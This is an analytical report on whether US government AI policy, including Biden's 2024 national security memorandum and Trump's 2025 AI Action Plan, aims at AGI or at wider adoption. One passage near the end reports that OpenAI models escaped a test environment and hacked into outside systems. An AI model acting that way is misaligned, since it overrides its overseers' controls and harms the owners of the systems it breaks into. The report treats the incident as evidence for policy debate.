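# Does US Government AI Strategy Aim at AGI or at Broad Adoption?

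## What it would mean for Washington to aim at AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in its plainest sense, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Several American companies say they are building it, or something close to it under another name. The federal government controls much of what they need, including building permits on federal land and export licences for chips, and its own agencies are a very large customer. Since 2023 two administrations have issued orders and plans on AI, and Congress has debated bills and funded programmes. That record is consistent with a push toward AGI, but also with a government that mostly wants offices, armies and allies to use American AI, however capable that AI turns out to be.

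The companies' own documents vary more than talk of a "race to AGI" suggests. OpenAI makes the strongest commitment to AGI. In its 2018 charter, it gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and undertakes to try to build AGI directly. Euronews (2026) reported in April that a newer statement of principles gives AGI much less weight, as one part of a broader rollout of AI. But OpenAI has kept the goal, and the policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) issued in June still states the AGI mission in its first sentence.

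Google DeepMind began in 2010 as a laboratory for "general AI systems". It now describes its work as building the next generation of AI, and mentions AGI as something that comes "ultimately". According to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the mission of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is to see the world safely through the transition to "transformative AI". Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-minded developers at the front. It also expects to create entities whose abilities may rival or exceed those of humans, so the difference from AGI is largely one of vocabulary.

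Meta's stated goal is superintelligence, the stage after AGI. In a July 2025 letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg promised a superintelligence for each person's own goals, and contrasted this with rivals who he said would direct the technology centrally at automating all valuable work. Fortune (2025) argued that Meta's real mission was still to improve the apps that carry its advertising. Elon Musk's xAI merged with SpaceX in 2026 and is now called SpaceXAI. Its description of itself, SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe*, mentions AI tools that speed up scientific discovery but not AGI.

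These are self-descriptions written for recruits, customers and investors, and only OpenAI's has AGI as the stated mission. Still, each company has at least one sentence stating its purpose, and Washington has no equivalent. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group that wants the government to pursue AGI, complained in a 2025 memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, that China had at least two national programmes openly working toward AGI and the United States had none by that name.

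### Why AGI makes an awkward target

A president who wanted to make AGI a national goal would need a written definition of what counts as reaching it. Whether some existing systems already qualify depends on which current definition is used.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI presented on 3 September 2026, is the clearest case. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. OpenAI itself made no official declaration.

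OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nobody has shown that Astra meets either condition in this definition, the range of paid work or the ability to work without supervision. OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. This is impressive, but it is far from a comparison with people across most of the economy.

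The research firm Forrester, by contrast, classes Astra as an early form of "competent AGI", Diario TI reported in *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*. Its analysts use a looser standard, asking whether a system can learn, collaborate and build tools. They concede that Astra's learning lasts only for a session and that its collaboration is unreliable. Their category also allows for close human supervision, which the charter's word "autonomous" seems to rule out.

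ARC Prize, a foundation, tests how efficiently a system picks up new skills. In its ARC-AGI-3 test, a model has to explore unfamiliar environments, infer the goal and plan its moves without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% when ARC Prize ran it in the same software wrapper it uses for every company, and 99.9% in a wrapper that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call this AGI, because the environments are closed puzzles with fixed rules.

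Google DeepMind's researchers have proposed replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with levels that grade how broad its abilities are and how well it performs. The Special Competitive Studies Project used this scheme in its memo, writing that "virtuoso" levels of AGI had not arrived and that the next level would come within the year. The levels are a sensible way to measure AI systems but an ambiguous national goal, because a government could truthfully claim to have reached some level of AGI already.

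Congress can tell when a moon landing has succeeded and stop funding the programme, but people disagree about what would count as reaching AGI. In September 2026, a supporter of the looser definition could have said that private companies had already reached it without a federal programme, while a supporter of the charter's definition could have said that years of work remained. Superintelligence, which in research usage means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, sets a higher bar but raises the same difficulty. The word also doesn't help much in reading recent federal documents, because the executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" as its official term for all AI since 29 September 2026. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) explains that, in the order that adopted the term, it covers exactly what "artificial intelligence" already covered in federal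 law.

### Three aims that share a building permit

Federal AI policy could have at least three different goals. The first is to have AGI built, either by the government or by someone working for it. The second is frontier leadership, which means keeping the most capable general-purpose models of the day, known as frontier models, American, even if they never lead to AGI. The third is adoption, which means getting agencies, firms and foreign customers to use AI widely, whether or not the models are the best in the world.

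One way to tell these apart is to imagine that AI progress stopped tomorrow. Only someone aiming at AGI would have to call that a failure. Someone aiming at adoption would have lost little, since most organisations still have plenty to do with the models they have. Someone aiming at leadership might even be relieved if American models were ahead.

In practice the aims are hard to separate because the same policy often serves all of them. Faster permits, for example, help companies build data centers, the warehouses of specialised chips they use both to train AI models and to run them for users.

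- For AGI: the Special Competitive Studies Project proposed a "world-class AGI cluster" on a military base in the Washington region, partly because military land would bring rapid permitting. A general would lead the project.
- For frontier leadership: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has supported President Trump's push to expand energy supply on the ground that it helps the country "win the AI race". The race he describes is against other countries, and a bigger lead counts as success at any level of capability.
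- For adoption: every query to a chatbot uses data-center capacity too. A hospital network or a tax office that wants AI tools needs the same buildings, and OpenAI's policy agenda presents AI infrastructure as an engine of local and national growth.

A permit is therefore weak evidence of motive. An official who signs one might hold any of the three aims, or might just want construction jobs. A choice in which the aims conflict would show which one the government puts first. When chips are scarce, for example, it could reserve them for one very large training run or spread them among thousands of users. It could sell advanced chips to a foreign buyer, which spreads American technology abroad, or withhold them to protect the American lead.

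### Four tests

We can judge whether Washington is aiming at AGI by checking if the government names AGI as a goal, funds it, gives up other things for it, and prepares for its arrival.

Naming AGI as a goal is the easiest of these. A law, order or strategy would do this if it made building AGI an objective, and preferably defined it. A strategy that mentions only leadership, dominance or adoption would not count. China's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, one of the two programmes in the Special Competitive Studies Project's memo, has the goal in its name. Remarks by individual officials fall in between, because an official can predict AGI without anyone having decided to pursue it.

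Whether funding aims at AGI depends more on its purpose than on its amount. Chatbot licences for civil servants and contracts for drone software are AI spending, but not AGI spending. Research is harder to classify. In 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a $2 billion campaign on contextual reasoning, explainability and common sense in machines. The memo calls these crucial stepping stones toward AGI, and they may well be. On a strict reading, the campaign still does not count as aiming at AGI, because an agency can fund such research without having AGI as its goal.

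What the government is willing to sacrifice is probably the most informative test, and the easiest to misread. A sacrifice points to an AGI aim only if it would make little sense without the prospect of AGI. Refusing to sell advanced chips to China costs American companies revenue, but a government that expected AI to stay roughly as capable as it is now might also refuse, to keep its military edge. Depriving other agencies of computing power for years to supply a single training programme would point to an AGI aim.

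Preparation covers what a government does on the assumption that AGI is coming. OpenAI's agenda gives a fair idea of what that would involve. The company wants Congress to require federal evaluations of the most capable models and to have officials monitor progress toward recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems. It also suggests public wealth funds, new safety nets for workers, and plans for containing dangerous models. A government that dealt only with existing harms, such as fraud and deepfakes, would not be preparing for AGI.

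Two bodies from late 2026 show why the details of a mandate matter. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force is to draw up "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. The government now uses the term so widely that this could mean preparing for machines that outthink people or for near-term threats such as phishing emails. The Justice Department's own task force has a clearer purpose, which is ordinary law enforcement applied to a new tool. It targets foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, as Engadget reported in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

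| Test | A yes would look like | A no would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Names AGI as a goal | A law, order or strategy that makes building AGI an objective | Goals of leadership or adoption only; AGI appears as a forecast, if at all |
| Funds it | Money whose stated purpose is to build AGI | Money for AI tools, chips or research with other purposes |
| Gives up other things for it | Costs that make sense only if AGI is within reach | Costs that would also make sense if AI stayed as it is |
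| Prepares for its arrival | Monitoring, emergency plans and economic measures for AI at or beyond human level | Measures against present-day harms only |

Some of these tests are better evidence than others. A government that feared AGI, or merely expected a company to build it, would also prepare for it, so preparation alone doesn't show that a government wants AGI. Funding and sacrifice are better evidence. The tests can also miss a government that helps private laboratories because it hopes they will build AGI, but never says so in writing. From outside, such a government would look much like one that aims for leadership in AI, and the difference might matter only when the laboratories wanted something that wasn't needed to keep the lead.

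### Who decides, and who can spend

No single office makes federal AI policy. The president sets direction through executive orders and memoranda, which bind the agencies until a later president withdraws them. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy drafts much of the strategy and coordinates research across the government, but runs no large programmes of its own. The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models. The Energy Department has the national laboratories and their supercomputers, and the Defense Department, also called the Department of War since 2025, buys AI for the armed forces.

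In October 2026 Trump added the Super Intelligence Force to this arrangement. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump instructed it to coordinate federal efforts so that America continues to lead the world in super intelligence, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). Of the three aims, this is leadership, even though the instruction mentions super intelligence.

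Only Congress can make money available, because the Constitution bars any payment from the Treasury without an appropriation, which is money that Congress has provided by law. The president's annual budget is a request for appropriations. Once Congress has acted, the departments can commit the money through contracts, grants and loans, within the purposes and limits that Congress set. The White House can tell them which projects to put first, but it cannot create new funds. For this reason, executive orders routinely end with a clause that makes the order subject to available appropriations.

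The executive branch can still do a lot for AI companies without a vote or money from Congress, by granting permits, leases on federal land, export licences and access to government data. An executive order that promises something ambitious is weaker evidence of an aim than an appropriation that pays for it. Control of Congress is also about to change. After the November 2026 elections, Engadget expected the incoming Democratic majorities to investigate what technology companies had been doing during Trump's first two years back in office.

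## The 2024 national security memorandum on AI

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, was the fullest statement of federal strategy toward advanced AI before 2025. According to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, officials told CSIS that early Cold War strategy papers had inspired the memorandum. One of those papers was NSC-68, which in 1950 recommended a massive arms build-up in response to the Soviet nuclear programme. Because it drew on such papers, NSM-25 is a natural place to look for a national AGI goal.

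### How a national security memorandum works

A national security memorandum is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Presidents have issued such directives under many titles since the Second World War, and the Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that a new title does not necessarily signal a new purpose. Many stay classified for years or decades, but Biden published most of NSM-25 and kept one annex secret.

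National Security Council staff usually draft national security memoranda and settle the text with the departments. Executive Order 14110, Biden's broad AI order of 30 October 2023, required White House national security officials to write one that would guide the adoption of AI and address its use by adversaries, as Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) explains. The drafting took about a year.

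Such a memorandum has the same legal force as an executive order for the agencies it addresses, according to the Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order*. It places no duties on private companies, so their participation is voluntary. The closing section of NSM-25 rules out lawsuits based on the memorandum and contains the usual clause on appropriations.

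Biden's memorandum set dozens of deadlines, but an agency that missed one faced no penalty except the president's displeasure. The main check was a requirement that seven departments and agencies report on their work to the president, through his national security adviser, within 270 days and then every year for at least five years. They did not have to publish the reports. This system depends on the White House wanting the tasks done, and a new president may not. Such a president could ignore the memorandum without withdrawing it.

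### General-purpose models, but no AGI

Biden based the memorandum on the premise that the AI field had gone through a "paradigm shift", mostly outside government. Progress now depended on enormous computing power and expertise concentrated in the private sector. This was clearest for large language models, but it also applied to a wider class of "increasingly general-purpose and computationally intensive systems". The drafters saw little sign that the forces behind this progress (better algorithms, more efficient chips, more investment and more training data) were weakening. They therefore expected that a shared general model could take over many jobs for which agencies had used separate, specialized tools.

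According to CSIS, the memorandum concentrates on frontier models and mostly leaves out the AI of the previous decade, such as face recognition. It defines a frontier model as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", judged by widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments.

The terms "artificial general intelligence", "AGI" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the public text. The definition of a frontier model does not indirectly refer to AGI either, because it is relative to the cutting edge, and some model is always near the cutting edge, even in a year without progress.

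Executive Order 14110 had instead used computation as its measure. It required companies to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and large developers had to share their safety test results with the government (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024, *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development*). A company knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins, but it learns what a model can do only by testing it. However, a run above the threshold could still produce a disappointing model. The rule gave the government early notice of large projects but set no goal for them.

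The memorandum sets three objectives for the United States: to lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to have the government use powerful AI for national security with safeguards, and to develop a stable international framework for governing AI. These objectives include leadership and adoption but do not mention AGI.

### The main orders and the aims they served

The memorandum's orders are better evidence of its aims than its stated objectives, because stating an objective commits the government to little. The table lists the main orders that had deadlines, with dates counted from the day Biden signed the memorandum.

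| Order | Due | Closest aim |
|---|---|---|
| Form a working group on buying AI for defense and intelligence | 23 November 2024 | Adoption |
| Form a coordination group of the agencies' chief AI officers | 8 December 2024 | Adoption |
| Explore faster visa processing for people in sensitive technologies | 22 January 2025 | Frontier leadership |
| Review intelligence priorities to cover foreign threats to American AI | 22 January 2025 | Frontier leadership |
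| Build classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks | 21 February 2025 | Preparation |
| Seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 | Preparation |
| Start a pilot on frontier-scale training with federated computing and data | 22 April 2025 | Frontier leadership |
| Issue agency rules that match the governance framework | 22 April 2025 | Adoption |

The memorandum's orders on AI leadership concerned what AI laboratories need. Biden made it a national security priority to let skilled foreigners enter and work in the country, and told three departments to use all their legal powers to attract them. He also had intelligence agencies list the weak points in the AI supply chain, including chips. The export rules on advanced chips were separate measures, but CSIS thinks the memorandum finally gave allies the full reason for them, the strategic importance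 of frontier AI.

The memorandum's security measures for AI laboratories centred on "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make it much cheaper to recreate or use a model. The leading example is a trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Biden made protecting the AI sector a top intelligence priority and told agencies to warn developers about spies and hackers. CSIS reasoned that it makes little sense to spend tens of billions of dollars on models that China could steal for almost nothing.

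The administration's goals for electricity far exceeded the memorandum's means of meeting them. In the National Defense University speech announcing the memorandum, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, warned that the country risked falling behind unless it added tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power within a few years (Sullivan 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). Total American generating capacity was about 1,250 gigawatts. The memorandum only told the White House chief of staff to coordinate efforts to speed up permits and approvals, and CSIS read the word "coordinate" as an admission that Congress and the states held most of the authority.

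Biden went further in January 2025, days before he left office. In Executive Order 14141 he directed the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal sites that companies could lease for frontier data centers. The government would provide land and faster approvals, while the companies would pay for construction and decide what to train. The order strengthened the commitment to keeping frontier computing in the United States, but it still did not create a public programme to build any particular kind of AI.

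The memorandum's most forward-looking provisions are its orders on testing. The AI Safety Institute was to test frontier models, with their developers' consent, to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. It was also to test whether models could cause harm autonomously or automate the development of other dangerous models. The last capability is close to the recursive self-improvement that OpenAI wants officials to monitor. But if the institute found a serious danger, it could only tell the developer and recommend a remedy. Biden also commissioned two economic studies, on the market for AI talent and the industry's competitive position, but neither covered AI's possible effects on employment. These measures prepared the government for dangerous models but did rather little to prepare it for AGI.

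Two of the memorandum's orders could in principle have served an AGI programme, though neither instructed anyone to train a frontier model. One called for an Energy Department pilot on frontier-scale training, and the other told the defense, energy and intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI when they planned new computing facilities. In the same passage, Biden told the National Science Foundation to distribute computing power among universities, nonprofits and independent researchers, whereas one very large training run would have required concentrating it.

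### The governance framework

The White House published rules to accompany the adoption orders on the same day, in its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The rules applied to all AI in national security systems, including the older kinds that the memorandum largely left out, and sorted uses by risk.

Agencies could not use AI to target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to make the final decision on a person's immigration status. They had to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and trained staff in charge.

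A second group of uses counted as "high impact", such as identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military or police action. Agencies had to write a risk assessment for these uses, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and keep monitoring it. They were not supposed to use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. But a chief AI officer could waive the risk practices when they would seriously impede critical operations, according to CSIS. Parrish and colleagues report that the ACLU, a civil liberties group, objected that the agencies were being "left to police themselves".

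Biden administration officials defended these rules as a way to speed up adoption. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI* (2024), one official argued that agencies experiment less when they haven't been told what is permitted. CSIS finds this plausible because civil servants worry about breaking rules they don't know about. It is hard to say whether the rules sped up adoption, because the administration changed before the April 2025 deadline for agencies to adopt them.

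### An AGI strategy in all but name?

There is a reasonable case that the memorandum aimed at AGI. Its drafters concentrated on general-purpose models, expected them to keep improving, and treated their weights as secrets that spies might try to steal. The White House fact sheet described as its "fundamental premise" that advances at the frontier would soon matter for national security. Sullivan said that some experts expected capabilities to grow exponentially, perhaps "well within this decade", and that if they were right the country might be close to one of the largest technological shifts in history. Someone who believed AGI was imminent and wanted America to reach it first would have ordered many of the same measures.

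But in the same speech Sullivan gave equal attention to experts who thought that AI had reached a plateau or soon would, and that applying existing systems mattered most. He wanted a policy that was ready for both possibilities. This was a sensible hedge, but a government that hedges on whether AGI is coming has not made it a goal. He also said it was good that taxpayers did not have to pay the full cost of training AI. His sharpest warning was that the country could fail to use its AI, and so "have the best team but lose because we didn't put it on the field".

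Officials' statements better support the adoption reading. The fact sheet described the memorandum as "designed to galvanize federal government adoption of AI", and Bloomberg's *White House Urges Agencies To Adopt AI for Military, Spy Use* (2024) interpreted it the same way. This reading explains the second objective and the framework very well. It explains the provisions on visas, counterintelligence and electric power less well, because an agency that only wanted good software could buy it without caring so much who led the field in five years.

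NSM-25 is best described as a frontier leadership strategy joined to an adoption plan. If AI progress had stopped the day after it was issued, the adoption orders would have kept nearly all their value and the leadership orders a good part of theirs. The memorandum partly meets one of the four tests, because it prepares in a limited way for more dangerous models. Whatever Biden's officials expected in private, it does not name AGI, provide money, or require any agency to give up something that only the prospect of AGI would justify.

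The secret annex leaves a little doubt about whether the memorandum aimed at AGI. Officials said on the press call that the annex dealt primarily with threats from adversaries. A large programme to build AGI would also have needed money from Congress, which at the time had not even funded the science part of the CHIPS Act, as Sullivan complained.

### What became of the memorandum

Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum. Only two of its dated orders came due in that time, those for the procurement working group and the coordination group. The next batch was due two days after Donald Trump's inauguration. The White House completed one task immediately by publishing the framework. It is difficult for outsiders to establish how much the agencies did on the rest, because their reports went to the president. The testing work survived in some form, as the AI Safety Institute's successor,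 CAISI, still tests frontier models.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day, including its reporting threshold. He also ordered officials to end his predecessor's measures regulating advanced models (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Executive Order 14141 lasted until July 2025, when Trump replaced it with his own data-center order. NSM-25 remained formally in force for well over a year after the inauguration.

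On 5 June 2026, Trump rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That phrase is broad enough to cover the governance framework, which the new memorandum has not revived, so neither NSM-25 nor the framework has legal force in late 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a shift from prioritising governance to prioritising speed of adoption. EPIC, a privacy group, criticises it on similar grounds in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare sees more caution in the new directive than they do.

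Trump's memorandum keeps much of the substance. Trump also wants agencies to get the newest frontier models quickly, and he offers laboratories help against theft. The memorandum keeps some safeguards, including testing requirements and a duty to respect civil liberties, and adds a demand that no supplier be able to switch off a system the military depends on. It drops the orders on foreign talent and the objective of building an international framework. It is not addressed to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. It does not mention AGI either, and the first of its four pillars is "adoption".

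## The 2025 AI Action Plan

The second Trump administration published its own AI strategy on 23 July 2025, almost a year before it replaced Biden's memorandum. The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), better known as America's AI Action Plan, recommends 103 actions to federal agencies, on topics ranging from power lines to deepfakes. It is much broader than either president's national security memorandum, so a general federal aim of building AGI would be most likely to appear here.

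### From executive order to published plan

Trump commissioned the plan on 23 January 2025 in Executive Order 14179, which gave his advisers 180 days to produce it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists three authors: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, then the president's special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. All three signed the introduction.

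Dean Ball, a senior policy adviser at OSTP, wrote most of the plan. He had come from a think tank and spent about four months in the job. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave soon after he left, Ball explained that OSTP "held the pen", meaning that it decided between agencies when they wanted conflicting changes. In practice, Ball usually made those decisions himself.

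OSTP asked the public for ideas and received a little over 10,000 comments, including some from Hollywood actors and dairy farmers' groups. Ball found a small number of them extremely useful, such as detailed proposals on electricity for data centers. But he had done most of his research before he joined the government, and he estimated that by late April the draft was about 75% similar to the published version.

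The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that Ball later joined, framed its recommendations for the plan around competition with China, barriers to adoption, and the unique nature of AGI. The finished plan discusses China and barriers to adoption at length but never mentions AGI.

Ball also departed from the usual White House clearance process, in which every agency with a stake comments on the full draft. He sent each agency only the passages that concerned it and ran what he described as 20 to 40 small negotiations in parallel. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan* that a wider review would probably have squashed a lot of interesting ideas. His process gave him unusual control over the vocabulary, although the other White House offices saw the whole text about a month before release and could have objected to any word.

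The plan itself has no legal force. Trump did not sign it, and Ball calls it a "should" document without any "shalls", the word that makes a sentence in an executive order a command. The law firm McDermott, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), likewise describes its contents as nonbinding policy goals. Trump did sign three executive orders alongside it, which bind the agencies and cover exports of American AI, permits for data centers, and ideological bias in the AI that agencies buy. Bullock wrote on the day of release, in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), that the plan's value would depend on such orders and on what the agencies did next.

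Ball chose actions that agencies could take with their existing legal powers and budgets. This made the plan easier to carry out, but it also ruled out anything on the scale of a national AGI programme. The absence of such a programme is weaker evidence against an AGI aim than it looks. The absence of AGI as a stated goal is stronger evidence, because stating a goal requires no new powers or funding.

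### The three pillars

The drafters grouped the actions into three "pillars". Innovation has 58 of them, infrastructure 29, and international diplomacy and security 16.

Much of the innovation pillar is deregulation. The AI Action Plan recommends that agencies find and repeal rules that slow AI down, and that they limit AI funding for states whose own AI laws might make the money less effective. It also recommends support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Other recommendations are to create sites where companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision, retrain workers whose jobs AI displaces, build automated laboratories and assemble large scientific datasets. Federal employees whose work could benefit from frontier language models would get access to them, and the Pentagon would list tasks to hand over to AI.

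The infrastructure pillar is mainly about land, electricity and chips. Data centers would get simpler environmental reviews and access to federal land, and power plants would not close early while demand is rising. The plan also calls for more chip factories in the United States and more training for electricians and heating and cooling technicians. For the military and intelligence agencies, it proposes data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states.

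The third pillar promotes some AI exports and restricts others. The Commerce Department would collect proposals for "full-stack" export packages, which bundle chips, models, software and standards for friendly countries. It would also enforce chip export controls more strictly, perhaps through features that verify a chip's location, and add controls on components of chipmaking machines. CAISI would test frontier models for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Laboratories that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

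### What the vocabulary shows

The count below covers the title, the opening quotation from Trump, the introduction and the three pillars with their headings. It leaves out the contents page, page headers and footnotes. It includes only whole words, so "embrace" does not add to "race", except that the figure for "export" includes one use of "exporting".

| Word | Uses | Where and how |
|---|---|---|
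| AGI, or the full phrase | 0 | |
| Superintelligence | 0 | |
| Frontier | 13 | 11 concern leading AI; the others are about scientific discovery and new energy sources |
| Adoption | 22 | Mostly the use of AI, but one is about employers taking on apprentices |
| Export | 16 | 12 concern restrictions on exports and 4 concern selling |
| Race | 9 | 8 come before the first pillar begins |

By word count, adoption ranks first, exports second and "frontier" third, but these counts are a weak guide to the plan's priorities. Most uses of "export" are about denying chips and machines to rivals rather than selling American AI. "Race" sets the tone of the introduction but appears only once in the recommendations, in a passage on the electricity grid.

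The actions themselves are a better guide. The plan has 30 headings, and the first action under each makes up a sample that anyone can check. The table sorts these 30 actions by the reason the plan gives for each.

| Aim | Actions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Building AGI | 0 | |
| Frontier leadership | 7 | Protect AI companies from hackers and insiders; explore ways to locate exported chips |
| Adoption | 10 | Set up test sites for AI tools; train workers in AI skills; assemble export packages |
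| Leadership and adoption alike | 5 | Simplify environmental reviews for data centers; stabilise the grid |
| None of the three | 8 | Set a standard for detecting deepfake evidence; screen DNA orders; test frontier models for security risks |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The adoption count includes a DARPA programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, because the plan justifies it as a way to use AI in high-stakes national security work. It also includes the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. Without those two, adoption would have eight actions, barely more than leadership. A different sample might put leadership ahead, but it would contain no AGI action, because none of the 103 actions recommends building AGI.

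The action in the sample that comes closest to aiming at AGI is under "Advance the Science of AI". The Action Plan recommends investing in research to keep America ahead in discovering "new and transformative paradigms that advance the capabilities of AI". An AGI programme would want such research too, but the Action Plan sets no target for what the research should achieve, and the action is to make it a priority in a later research plan. This is frontier leadership, since the purpose is for America to make the next breakthrough, whatever it turns out to be.

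### What the race is for

The AI Action Plan opens by placing the United States in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Ball told Statecraft that the president's sole objective for the plan was to "achieve American AI dominance". The introduction's next sentence explains how a country gets there: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. The expected rewards include new drugs and materials, better-paid jobs and the decipherment of ancient scrolls. Rubio described victory in similar terms in the White House (2025) press release, saying he wanted the world to continue to "run on American technology".

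The plan's race differs from a race to build AGI in what counts as winning. A country racing to AGI would try to reach a level of capability before anyone else, and its share of the foreign market would matter only as a source of money or data. In the plan's race, the United States could have the best model and still lose if its allies ran their hospitals and ministries on Chinese systems. It could also win without anyone building AGI. The plan compares the contest to the space race but does not name a single goal comparable to the Moon landing.

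The plan's innovation pillar begins with a sentence stating that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" and must also lead in applying them. The web version, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, adds that growth ultimately comes from the uses of technology.

The AI Action Plan states its priorities most clearly under the heading "Enable AI Adoption". It argues that the bottleneck today is "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations, and not necessarily a shortage of models or tools. Someone trying to reach AGI first would see the bottleneck in chips, electricity or research ideas. If AI progress had stopped in July 2025, most of the problem described in that section would have remained, and most of the proposed remedies would still have applied.

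The tone of the introduction can still mislead. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Zvi Mowshowitz approved of most of the plan's substance but objected to its opening as written in "Full Racing Mindset". His distinction is fair, because the language of an all-out race could encourage officials to treat caution as losing, even when the plan's actions concern permits and training grants.

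### The argument over the missing term

On the day of the launch, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*. Pethokoukis (2025) praised the plan for being honest that it was an attempt to keep the country competitive, but found it "conspicuously silent" on AGI and superintelligence. He worried that this left the country exposed to machines that might one day outthink their makers and act against their wishes, a risk he thought was probably not zero. He wanted the government to consider measures such as new doctrines of deterrence, tighter control of computing power and rigorous tests of whether AI systems do what their makers intend.

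A week later, *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, called the omission "a good thing". It argued that AGI has no clear definition and that the concept may matter to people in the industry but doesn't help a government decide how to develop and deploy AI. It also argued that talk of imminent AGI frightens students and parents while bringing the laboratories more users and revenue, and that the country lacks careful, evidence-based adoption.

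These two positions conflict less than their headlines suggest. The CNAS argument is strong against making AGI a national target but weaker against preparing for AGI, since governments routinely prepare for events they can't define precisely, such as the next pandemic. Pethokoukis asked Washington to prepare for AGI, not to build it. Both commentators read the plan as a strategy for competitiveness and adoption.

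In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside systems. Two other CNAS researchers responded with *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot*. The incident gives some support to each side. It was serious whether or not the models were AGI, which suggests that the label matters little, but it also involved the kind of uncontrolled behaviour that Pethokoukis had wanted officials to plan for.

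Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) made a narrower complaint, that the plan ignored how AGI and superintelligence would worsen the "black box" problem, the difficulty of knowing why a model gave a particular answer. This is only half right. The plan acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and recommends research on the problem, but it does not discuss how the problem might change if the systems became far more capable than people.

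### What the drafter has said about AGI

Ball made two remarks that bear on the omission, though neither directly explains it. In August 2025 he told The Cognitive Revolution that AGI was "so nebulous as a concept". By his own standard, true AGI would have to be as flexible as a person and learn from as few examples, and he didn't think that was especially close. He instead expected a kind of "cognitive Boeing 737" between 2027 and 2030. An airliner can't land on a branch as a bird can, and it wastes energy by comparison, but it is enormously useful.

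His other remark, made in mid-2026 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, is more revealing. He said he had written both for official Washington in 2025 and for the same people a little later, when he expected them to be "30% more AGI pilled", that is, more convinced that AGI is coming and will change a great deal. He hoped they would then reread the plan and understand it differently. He conceded that critics could call this "five-dimensional chess".

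If Ball is right about his intentions, some actions have a second purpose. The Pentagon, for example, would sign agreements giving it priority access to private computing power in a national emergency. The drafters justified this by the needs of a major war. The show notes to the 2026 interview connect the action with the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and with the idea of linking the nation's data centers in a crisis. Someone who expects AGI soon might read the action as preparation for a government takeover of the industry's computers. Ball doubted that the government would ever do this, because the state and the laboratories depend on each other.

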